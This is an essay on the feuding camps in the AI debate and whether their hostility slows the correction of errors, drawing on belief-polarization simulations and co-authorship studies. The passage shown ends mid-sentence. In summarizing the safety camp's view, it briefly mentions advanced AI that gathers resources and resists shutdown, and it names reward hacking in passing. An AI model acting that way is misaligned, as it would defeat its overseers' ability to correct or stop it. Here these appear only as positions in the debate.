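# Does hostility between camps in the AI debate damage the field's ability to correct its errors?

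## The four camps in the AI debate and how a field corrects its errors

The AI debate is a long-running argument over what artificial intelligence can do, what harm it causes or might cause, and how far governments should restrain the companies that build it. Many prominent participants belong, more or less willingly, to a camp, a loose group that shares a view of what matters most about AI and tends to trust its own members' evidence. The AI safety camp worries mainly about systems that people cannot control or that could cause a catastrophe. The AI ethics camp worries about present harms such as bias, surveillance, labor conditions and concentrated power. Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster and think most safety regulation is harmful. Skeptics think others overstate AI's abilities, its dangers, or both.

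Members of these camps often accuse each other of lying or of holding opinions for money, or say that their opponents don't deserve an answer. They also make factual claims that contradict each other, so some of those claims must be false. Whether the hostility helps the false claims survive is a separate question from who is right, and it is harder to answer than it looks.

### What each camp believes

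Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reduces the safety camp's case to two premises. The first is that engineers can build, fairly soon, a machine far better than people at the skills that matter for taking power. The second is that unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may develop quite different goals and put them first. The second premise draws on two older ideas: high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Häggström, a mathematician, says his sympathies lie mostly with this camp. Opponents call its members "doomers". According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), the best-known include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and, inside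 the industry, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential early critique of large language models, are leading figures on the ethics side. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of rival visions of AI, describes critical scholars who reject speculative futures and point to surveillance, labor exploitation and racial bias as the urgent risks. The two camps also differ in whom they most want to protect. According to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), safety research mostly expresses utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally and include future generations. Ethics research gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone could therefore accept all of the safety camp's forecasts and still rank the problems differently.

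Accelerationists think excessive caution is the greatest threat, because it could slow or stop progress that would benefit people. Their advocates include Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, venture capitalists with influence in the White House, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips. They accuse the safety camp of fronting for big companies that want regulation to crush smaller rivals. Critics reply that accelerationists make their own fortunes from the technology.

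The skeptics are the least organized of the four camps. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called their warnings overblown for years. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (no relation to Margaret) dismissed the danger of extinction as science fiction in a 2023 debate. Other skeptics doubt AI's abilities more than its dangers, and see talk of both as advertising.

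### Where the labels fail

Some people don't fit neatly into one camp. Häggström counts LeCun as an accelerationist, but LeCun fits the skeptics just as well. Bender belongs to the ethics camp but is also skeptical of what language models can do. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, owns a frontier AI company, and in September 2026 called a wave of alarm about AI a "psy op". That same month, he endorsed finding ways to pace AI development (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*).

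The camps also don't form two stable sides. Häggström notes that people have proposed all three possible alliances of two camps against the third among safety, ethics and acceleration. In that 2023 debate, LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark alongside Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström classes as an ethicist. Häggström himself wants safety and ethics to unite against the accelerationists. The ethicist Émile Torres groups safety with acceleration, arguing that both grew out of the same futurist movements and ultimately want superintelligence. The camps don't match party lines either. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an American right split between technology investors and populists such as Steve Bannon, and Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

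Bristow and colleagues make the fullest argument against the two-sided picture of ethics versus safety. People disagree on many separate questions, such as whether publicly released models pose a serious risk, whether AI companies' power is antidemocratic, and how much control anyone has over the technology's course. Their answers may correlate with camp, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The two camps also have much in common, including support for many of the same policies and the belief that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. Bristow and colleagues worry that the stereotype could become self-fulfilling. When people sort into exclusive groups, there are fewer "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or break with their own, which makes it harder for each group to understand the other.

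All of this is an objection to defining a camp by its members' shared beliefs. It is a weaker objection to defining a camp by whom its members trust, which is the definition that matters for error correction. Someone can hold an unusual mixture of views and still believe a number more readily when a friend reports it.

### From the pause letter to September 2026

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark heads, published an open letter to ask all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the text reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and said that unelected technology leaders should not decide. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

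The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a critique of language models by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days the four rejected the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They argued in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that harm comes from the people and corporations that deploy these systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

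In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Their companies continued to build AI, and signing the warning while building the technology made ethics researchers suspicious, as it still does. A year later, after the head of OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI left in a public quarrel, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) described "AI safety" as a phrase that everyone endorsed but each side defined differently.

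Bristow and colleagues wrote in the September 2024 revision of their paper that mainstream party politics had not entirely absorbed the divide. That had changed by April 2026, when Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. By Johnston's figure, the thread drew 173 million views. Some former colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Critics responded almost as quickly. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer traced the thread's early amplification to safety advocates' accounts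 and called it the start of a sophisticated public relations operation. Musk's "psy op" remark was a reply to Thayer. On 14 September, President Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026) and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Ten days later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies had begun trying to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

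Johnston tried to find out who was driving the backlash. He collected more than 10,000 posts by keyword, picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes. These included claims that effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) is a "doomer cult" and that METR, an organization that tests AI models, deserves no trust. Posts on each theme spiked right after the resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, though others had no known ties. Johnston's counts are good evidence of when the attacks spread and who was loud, but because he chose accounts that were already pushing the message, the counts can't show how much of the public's distrust the industry produced.

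### What counts as hostility

Hostility means treating opponents as dishonest, corrupt or unworthy of reply, while disagreement, however fierce, means only thinking them wrong. Margaret Mitchell was disagreeing when she said, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The two often appear together. Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023) included both the insult in its headline and the charge that the letter misrepresented Gebru's paper. Anyone can test that charge by comparing the letter with the paper, whatever they think of the insult.

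The complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected also mix arguments about method with accusations about character. Ethics researchers object that the safety camp assigns probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, and some also say that safety concerns are rooted in eugenics. Safety researchers object that their critics use words like "fetish" instead of arguments, while people on the safety side have dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues". Häggström expected the hostility to be roughly symmetrical but concluded that it was not, because calls for the other side to leave the debate came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. This is one participant's reading of the literature, not based on a count, and it covers only demands for silence, not the contempt and neglect that ethics researchers complain about.

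*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists four ways in which safety and ethics researchers deal with the tension between them: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging. Disengagement means working without answering or seriously discussing the other camp's positions. Distinguishing it from confrontation is useful because both can leave a criticism unanswered, but only confrontation involves ill will. Safety and ethics grew up in different disciplines, and Bristow and colleagues observe that in many cases the two communities have not substantively interacted. They add that this raises the risk of animosity, so disengagement may be a cause of hostility as well as an alternative to it.

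Complaints about conflicts of interest are the hardest to classify, because justified and hostile ones can start from the same fact. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute that published the pause letter. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. Talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products sound powerful, and Bristow and colleagues note that some ethics researchers want the safety camp to admit this whether or not the danger is real. Such a complaint is justified when others can verify the interest and it is given as a reason to check the claim more carefully. It becomes hostile when the interest is used to dismiss the claim without checking it. Thayer's funding ties were real, but inferring a planned operation from them required evidence of planning, and even proof of planning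 would not have settled whether the labs were racing toward self-improving systems. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, made a similar case about the publicity but conceded that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

The same test applies to accelerationists, whose investments are a reason to examine their arguments closely but not to ignore them. Disclosure helps readers judge such interests. Justen says at the outset that his employer receives money from Moskovitz's philanthropy, so readers can give his guide less weight if they see fit and still use it.

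### The four steps of error correction

Error correction is the process by which a false or overstated claim is found, checked and changed by those who made or repeated it. It has four steps:

1. Someone makes the criticism.
2. The criticism reaches the people who made or repeated the claim, and they consider it.
3. Someone can check it against data.
4. The claim changes. Its authors withdraw or restate it, and those who repeated it follow.

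In a hypothetical case, a safety group reports that a chatbot gave wrong advice about drug doses in 30 of 100 test conversations. A skeptic reads the report and argues that the chatbot was right in 12 of those 30, where the group's answer key was out of date. She publishes her objection, and the group reads it. The transcripts are public, so anyone can recount. The group changes its figure from 30 to 18, and the newspapers that printed the original figure report the correction.

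Hostility could stop this correction at any point. The skeptic might keep quiet because she expects abuse. The group might dismiss her message as another attack, refuse her the transcripts for fear of what she would do with them, or find it humiliating to back down in front of an enemy. But the correction could also fail if everyone were on good terms. She might never read safety reports. A company might own the transcripts and keep them secret for commercial reasons. Or the group might have claimed that chatbots will cause a disaster by 2040, which no one could check by recounting transcripts. An observer who sees only that the number stayed at 30 cannot tell which of these happened.

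The idea that a community corrects errors better than its individual members do has a long history. In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science, meaning that scientists suspend judgment until the evidence is in and then test every belief logically and empirically. He attributed the rarity of fraud to scrutiny by fellow experts, not to unusual honesty among scientists. Another of his norms, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim without regard to the personal or social attributes of the person making it. Hostility breaks that rule. Its effect on organized skepticism is less clear, because people who distrust an author have a strong motive to check the author's work.

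The philosopher Helen Longino explained why the checking should come partly from outsiders. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that a group whose members all share an assumption is unlikely to notice it. Critics with different assumptions can expose it, provided that four conditions hold:

- There are recognized venues for criticism.
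- There is uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism and do not merely coexist with it.
- Critics and authors share at least some standards by which to judge an argument.
- Intellectual authority is equal enough that status and power do not decide whose objection counts.

The AI debate strains all four of Longino's conditions. The ethics researchers' reply to the pause letter traveled through a web statement, social media and the press, where criticism spreads widely but nobody has to respond. The camps disagree about whether anyone may put a probability on an unprecedented catastrophe, so they lack a shared standard for one of the largest questions between them. Ethics researchers also complain that safety researchers disregard their expertise, and so do not treat them as equals. Longino's conditions also describe a single community, which the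 camps may never have been. Bender, in a post that OODA Loop republished, rejected talk of a "schism" between safety and ethics as ahistorical. The word implies that the two were once one field. If they never were, they had no habit of correcting each other for hostility to damage.

### Three possible answers

One view is that hostility makes errors last longer, because people dismiss sound criticism based on who makes it or hide their doubts from their own side. If so, claims that divide hostile camps should be corrected more slowly than claims that divide friendly ones, when both are equally easy to test and have equally open data. Corrections should also speed up when opponents find a way to work together.

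Another view is that hostility drives useful scrutiny, because opponents check work more closely than allies do. Gebru's objection to the pause letter may be an example, though she had an advantage because she had written the paper in question. If this view is right, we would expect opponents to find real errors that allies missed, and authors to fix them even if they resent the critic.

The remaining answer is that hostility is a symptom of a dispute that would stay unresolved without it. Bristow and colleagues suggest that one root of the quarrel between safety and ethics is a difference in credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim, in this case that AI will escape human control. They say this difference affects how far each side can assume that the other is acting in good faith. Someone who puts the risk near zero will naturally question the motives of people who warn about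 it. If this is right, the field should correct testable claims despite the hostility, and untestable ones should stay unresolved even among people who like each other.

Each answer can be true at a different step of error correction. Hostility might produce more criticism but also make its targets less willing to listen, and the net effect would then depend on which change is larger. We can't use the fight over Coxon's resignation to tell the answers apart, because the camps were openly hostile, much of the relevant evidence was inside companies, and the central claim was a forecast that no test could settle that month.

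## How distrust between groups can stop evidence from settling a question

A computer simulation can separate causes that were mixed together in the fight over Coxon's resignation. Its designer can make all the data public, choose a question that tests can settle, and vary only how much people distrust those who disagree with them. *Scientific Polarization*, by the philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), uses such a simulation to explain why researchers who share goals and read the same studies can still fail to agree, as in the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease. In the simulation, distrust of people with different beliefs was enough to prevent agreement.

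### The one-question model

In the model, simulated people, or agents, repeatedly choose between two actions, like doctors choosing between two treatments. The doctors all know that the old treatment works half the time, but they don't know whether the new one works somewhat more or somewhat less often. It actually works more often. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal devised the basic setup in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later adapted it to scientific communities.

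Each agent starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better. Every round then has three steps:

1. Agents with a credence above 0.5 give the new treatment to a fixed number of patients. The others use the old one.
2. The agents who tried the new treatment honestly report how many patients recovered, and everyone sees every report.
3. All agents revise their credences.

The old treatment's success rate is already known, so doubters, who keep using it, produce no new evidence and depend on reports from believers.

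If the agents trust all reports equally, the group always ends up agreeing, usually on the truth. Sometimes an unlucky run of results persuades everyone to give up the new treatment, and then nobody tests it again.

O'Connor and Weatherall changed the third step. Their agents are certain of their own results, but they doubt another agent's results more the further that agent's credence is from their own. This habit is fairly sensible, and Weatherall (2025) said in a lecture that it is common in science because researchers who trust their own reasoning often assume that people with very different opinions are unreliable.

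To revise a credence on a doubtful report, the agents use a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Let H be the claim that the new treatment is better and E the result that someone reports:

new credence in H = P(H | E) × t + P(H | not E) × (1 − t)

P(H | E) is the credence the listener would have if she were sure of the report, and P(H | not E) the credence she would have if she were sure it was false. The weight t is her trust, meaning the probability she gives to the reported result having really occurred. O'Connor and Weatherall set it as follows:

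t = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between the two people's credences, m is a mistrust factor that is the same for everyone, and P(E) is how likely the listener thought the result was before she heard about it. If the two people agree, d is 0 and t is 1, so she accepts the report in full. Once d × m reaches 1, t equals P(E), so the report doesn't change her credence.

### One report and several levels of distrust

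Suppose that the new treatment works 60% of the time if H is true and 40% of the time if H is false, and that a source reports 7 recoveries among 10 patients. That result is 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, times as likely if H is true. A listener with a credence of 0.3 in H has odds of 3 to 7. If she fully trusts the source, she multiplies those odds by 5.06 to get about 2.17 to 1, which is a credence of 0.68. If she were sure that the report was false, her credence would drop to 0.26.

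Now suppose m is 1.5 and the source's credence is 0.8, which makes d 0.5. The listener's prior probability for exactly 7 recoveries was 0.094, so her trust is 1 − 0.75 × 0.906, or 0.32. Her new credence is 0.6845 × 0.3207 + 0.26 × 0.6793, or about 0.40.

The two formulas together imply that, as long as d × m is no more than 1, the listener moves a fraction 1 − d × m of the distance she would have moved with full trust. At m = 1.5 she moves a quarter of the way from 0.30 to 0.68, and at m = 2 she doesn't move at all.

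| Mistrust factor m | Trust in the report | Listener's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 3, distrusted reports ignored | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 3, distrusted reports counted in reverse | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The last row comes from a second version of the model, which O'Connor and Weatherall call "anti-updating". They remove the cap on d × m, so trust can fall below P(E), and the listener then takes a distant source's report of evidence as a reason to think the evidence didn't occur. Ignoring a report, as in the first version, is loosely like treating its author as unworthy of reply, and counting it in reverse is loosely like treating the author as a liar. But the agents feel no ill will, and a low m represents only ordinary caution.

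### What the simulations found

O'Connor and Weatherall varied the size of the group from 2 to 20, the number of patients per round from 1 to 100, the new treatment's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, and m from 0 to 3. They ran each combination 1,000 times. They called a group polarized when some agents were more than 99% sure of the truth and all the rest preferred the worse treatment and were too far away in belief for the believers' reports to affect them.

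When agents ignored distrusted reports, half of all runs ended in polarization, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings went into the average. The effect of raising m, the level of mistrust, is more informative. At m = 1 or below, lasting polarization is impossible, because two credences can't differ by more than 1 and so every report keeps some influence. Agreement still took two to three times as long at m = 1 as with full trust. Just above 1, a few extreme doubters ignore the most confident sources. At m = 1.1, for example, someone with a credence of 0.04 ignores a source with a credence of 0.99. With enough mistrust, nearly every group split, even when the new treatment was obviously better.

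The split can grow out of a small difference. In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, two agents start with confidence of 0.6 and 0.3 in a true claim, and the more confident one sees 7 successes in 10 trials. Her confidence rises to 0.88, while the other agent's rises only to 0.45. Both move toward the truth, but the gap between them widens from 0.3 to 0.43, so the less confident agent will give the other's next report less weight.

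Higher mistrust also left more agents with the false belief. Treating distrusted agents' reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion usually made this worse, because it drove doubters' credences below 0.01. Moderate colleagues might have persuaded some of these doubters if reports from the most confident believers hadn't pushed them away.

O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results with other formulas for trust, provided that beyond some difference in belief a report had no positive influence. If a little influence always remains, the group eventually agrees, though it may take so long that the difference hardly matters in practice. It is therefore important to know whether members of the AI camps discount the other side's evidence heavily or completely, but this would be hard to tell from a few years of stalemate.

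The model also shows that distrust can block correction even when the three rival explanations don't apply: nobody keeps data secret, everyone receives every report, and enough testing would settle the question.

### How distrust bundles unrelated opinions

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others with no obvious connection to it. The usual explanation is a shared ideology or personality type. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2020), Weatherall and O'Connor showed that distrust could produce the same pattern without either. They gave each agent two unrelated questions of the same kind as before and made trust depend on both. If two agents' credences differ by a on one question and by b on the other, the distance between them is now √(a² + b²), up to a maximum of about 1.41.

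Suppose two AI researchers are certain of opposite answers about whether AI could cause human extinction, so that a is 1, but differ by only 0.2 on whether a particular chatbot gives biased medical advice. If m is 1 and they judge each other on the chatbot question alone, each changes their belief about the chatbot by 80% of what the other's data warrants. If they judge each other on both questions, the distance between them is 1.02, and each ignores the other's data about the chatbot.

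Weatherall and O'Connor first ran the model with groups already split on one question, with half of the agents certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood. When such a group also split on a new question, it tended to divide into the same two sides. At every setting they tried, the correlation between the two beliefs was higher than in comparison runs where agents judged the questions separately. Chance determined which side got the new question right. The old disagreement could equally represent a party label or other social identity, since the agents in this version never change their minds about it.

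Agents also formed bundles of belief when they began with random opinions on both questions. Polarization could last at a lower level of mistrust, with m just above 0.71 instead of 1, because agents' opinions could now be further apart. At high levels of mistrust the correlation weakened, but only because groups split into four factions, one for each combination of answers.

This complicates the view that hostility is only a symptom of disputes that no test can settle. If trust depends on everything people believe, a quarrel over an untestable forecast can stop them from correcting a false claim that they could easily test. The result assumes that each new disagreement adds to distrust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead judge each other by the subject on which they agree most. With more subjects to compare, they would then have more reasons to listen to each other,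 and someone who agreed with the other camp on a single issue could pass evidence between the camps.

### Why some stubbornness helps

A group whose members all trust one another can agree too soon. Zollman found that fully connected groups reached the truth less often than groups in which each agent heard from only two neighbors. When everyone sees the same misleading results at once, they may all abandon the better option. In a sparser network, a few agents are likely to miss those results, keep testing the better option and later win the others back. Giving agents strong initial beliefs had a similar benefit. Both changes helped by creating "transient diversity", a period in which agents disagree and so keep testing more than one option. But when Zollman combined sparse communication with strong initial beliefs, the diversity lasted too long, and groups often failed to agree within the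 10,000 rounds he allowed.

Later work supports both the benefit and the limit. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* applies this explanation to mental inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) reports simulations in which some bias toward one's existing beliefs may help a group learn, while too much leaves it polarized. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn that whatever creates the diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Weatherall and O'Connor found some benefit in their two-question model, where the share of true beliefs rose slightly as m went from 0 to 0.71, the range in which every agent still listens to every other.

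The benefit of communicating less may be small, though. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. Zollman had compared options with success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. With six agents who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the sparse network's advantage fell to about two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared by 53%. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, agents found the better option in 100% of runs in the sparse network and 99.12% in the full one, but the sparse network took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that a community would do better to collect more data or recruit more researchers than to communicate less.

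Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. He cited the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which is now known to be largely correct. On the standard account, medical researchers dropped it because of a flawed but widely read study from 1954. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analyzed the English-language literature from the decade before that study and found that researchers had abandoned the theory by the time it appeared. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann suspect that other historical examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

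There is also a psychological case for stubbornness. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and evaluate each other's arguments. On this view, the tendency to look for support for one's own side is a normal part of arguing. According to a passage on their theory in Discover's *Is Reasoning Built for Winning Arguments, Rather Than Finding Truth?*, this bias need not hurt a group, because it affects how people produce arguments much more than how they judge them. Each side can therefore find the best case for its own view and the faults in the other, and the group can still pick the better answer.

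The Wilson Quarterly (2011) describes a study that fits this account, in which people got about 10% of the answers right on a hard logic test when they worked alone and 80% when they worked in groups. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* disputes the evolutionary part of the theory, arguing that persuading others of what you already believe doesn't reliably benefit you, but that objection doesn't affect the group scores. A bigger problem with applying the scores to AI is that once someone explains the answer to a logic puzzle, the others can usually see that it is right, while few arguments between AI camps can be settled so clearly.

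Mercier and Sperber also describe how people guard against being misled. Listeners weigh a speaker's competence and goodwill, and check whether the message fits what they already believe. If it doesn't fit, the easiest response is to reject it. A speaker they distrust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing what follows. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents can't do this, because they exchange only data. Their model may therefore overestimate the damage distrust does in a debate where opponents still read each other's arguments. Any overestimate would be smaller where people refuse to read them.

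### When distrust helps and when it harms

Stubborn people help a group when they keep testing an option that others have neglected and eventually accept the evidence. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, the doubters do neither, because their preferred action yields no information and they ignore evidence from people whose beliefs are too far from their own. Similarly, an AI skeptic who doubts a reported danger adds to the evidence if she runs her own tests, even if she distrusts the people who reported it. If she only dismisses the report, the field is left with data from a single camp.

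The effect of distrust also depends on whether it is mutual. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2022), Jingyi Wu simulated a dominant group that ignored or devalued what a marginalized group reported. The marginalized group gained several advantages in learning. If ethics researchers are right that safety researchers disregard their expertise, Wu's result suggests that safety researchers may learn less than ethics researchers do.

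All of O'Connor and Weatherall's agents report honestly, so distrusting them is always a mistake. Real sources sometimes deceive, and O'Connor and Weatherall cite the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking while presenting itself as a scientific body. They also describe a model by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, who added an agent that tested only the worse option and got artificially good results. This agent misled the others, but much less when they could learn to discount its evidence.

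Some discounting is therefore rational. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents discount evidence from sources that disagree with them. Disagreement is easy to observe, but this rule also penalizes honest people who happen to be right. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest it is safer to discount sources whose results persistently differ from most other sources' results. This is harder to do when few sources exist. For example, there may be no independent test to compare with an AI company's test of its own model. The company's commercial interest is then a reason for caution, whichever camp it agrees with.

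For communities that have already split, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group should review the evidence, because each side may trust people whose views are closer to its own. Their updating rule shows how this could work. Take the listener at 0.3 again, with m at 2, and suppose two sources, one with a credence of 0.8 and the other with 0.5, each report 7 successes in 10. If she hears the source at 0.8 first, she ignores that report, and the report from the source at 0.5 then raises her credence to 0.53. If she hears the source at 0.5 first, her credence rises to 0.53, which is close enough to 0.8 that she takes the other report into account and ends at 0.68.

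An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order, so the rule is also flawed as an account of rational belief. O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that the rule is reasonable for an individual and that people do something similar, not that it is fully rational.

### What a model can establish

Weatherall and O'Connor call their work "how possibly" modeling, which looks for minimal conditions under which something could happen. Their agents have no careers, friends or reputations to protect. Real camps might stay divided for any of those reasons, or might overcome distrust in ways the model leaves out. Zollman (2025) defends such models by arguing that an experimenter can't ask people to stop being influenced by a bias to see how the group would behave without it. He adds that researchers often then compare the models with data, for instance by putting human subjects in a similar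 artificial setting.

Rosenstock and colleagues offer a useful standard for drawing practical lessons, which is to rely only on results that survive many changes to the model. They set this standard because a model's parameters don't correspond neatly to anything measurable, and a community can't know in advance how different two theories will turn out to be. They judge that the value of temporary disagreement passes this test. The link between complete disregard and lasting division has also held up well, across different trust formulas and with one, two or three questions. The finding that half of the runs ended in polarization does not pass. It can't be used to estimate how likely the AI camps are to stay divided, because O'Connor and Weatherall chose the values of m themselves and did not estimate m for any real community.

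## How much criticism passes between the camps

Nobody has measured how large the mistrust factor in O'Connor and Weatherall's model is for the AI camps. Researchers have measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and how often each camp's papers discuss the other field. Unlike the model's agents, real researchers may never read the other camp's reports.

### Who writes papers with whom

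For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialize in safety or ethics. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Many of these were irrelevant, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

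Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. For the author network, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

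Their main result is that 83.1% of links between authors stayed within safety or within ethics, where two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. This share of same-group links, called homophily, was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups counts once in the total but counts against each group separately. The percentages imply that of every 100 links, 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the groups. If the same authors had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about 49 would have crossed.

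Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors to find who connects the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. Homophily rose to 85.8% when they removed the 100 authors with the most links, and to 90.7% when they removed 400. They conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few people and would shrink quickly without them.

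### Problems with the 83% figure

The dependence on a few people has little to do with the division between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels randomly among the authors and repeated the test, and the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. In most co-author networks, a few prolific people link the rest, however one divides the network.

The distance between the groups is also modest. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other.

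A more serious problem is that the labels come from the same papers as the links. A paper's terms count toward the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors are likely to get the same label. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because its terms would have made at least one of them mixed. Each of the 17 crossing links must therefore involve at least one mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. Mixed authors make up 51% of authors with two or more papers. The 83.1% figure thus doesn't describe people who work exclusively on safety or ethics, although Roytburg and Miller present it that way.

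The terms also identify topics rather than camps. "Explainability" and "testing" are on the safety list, and "copyright" and "hate speech" are on the ethics list. An engineer who studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards, gets a safety label even if she thinks the extinction debate is silly. Specialists usually write with others in their specialty, whether or not they dislike anyone outside it. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomized versions of itself. To learn whether the separation is unusual, they would have needed to compare it with the separation between two neighboring specialties on good terms.

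Most importantly for error correction, co-authorship doesn't measure criticism. Two camps could regularly criticize each other's work without writing a paper together, and co-authors can share the same mistake. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which can coexist with an exchange of ideas. Their result is still relevant to the first step of correction, because co-authors read each other's drafts. A safety researcher with no co-authors from the ethics side is less likely to hear an ethics researcher's objection before publication.

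### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field, which is closer to criticism. They collected 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything the two main AI ethics conferences had published since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. They include preprints because much safety work never goes through a conference.

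A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and scored each from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, a passing citation earns 2, and a paper needs to discuss the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields, to get 3 or 4. "Integration" measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four possible combinations:

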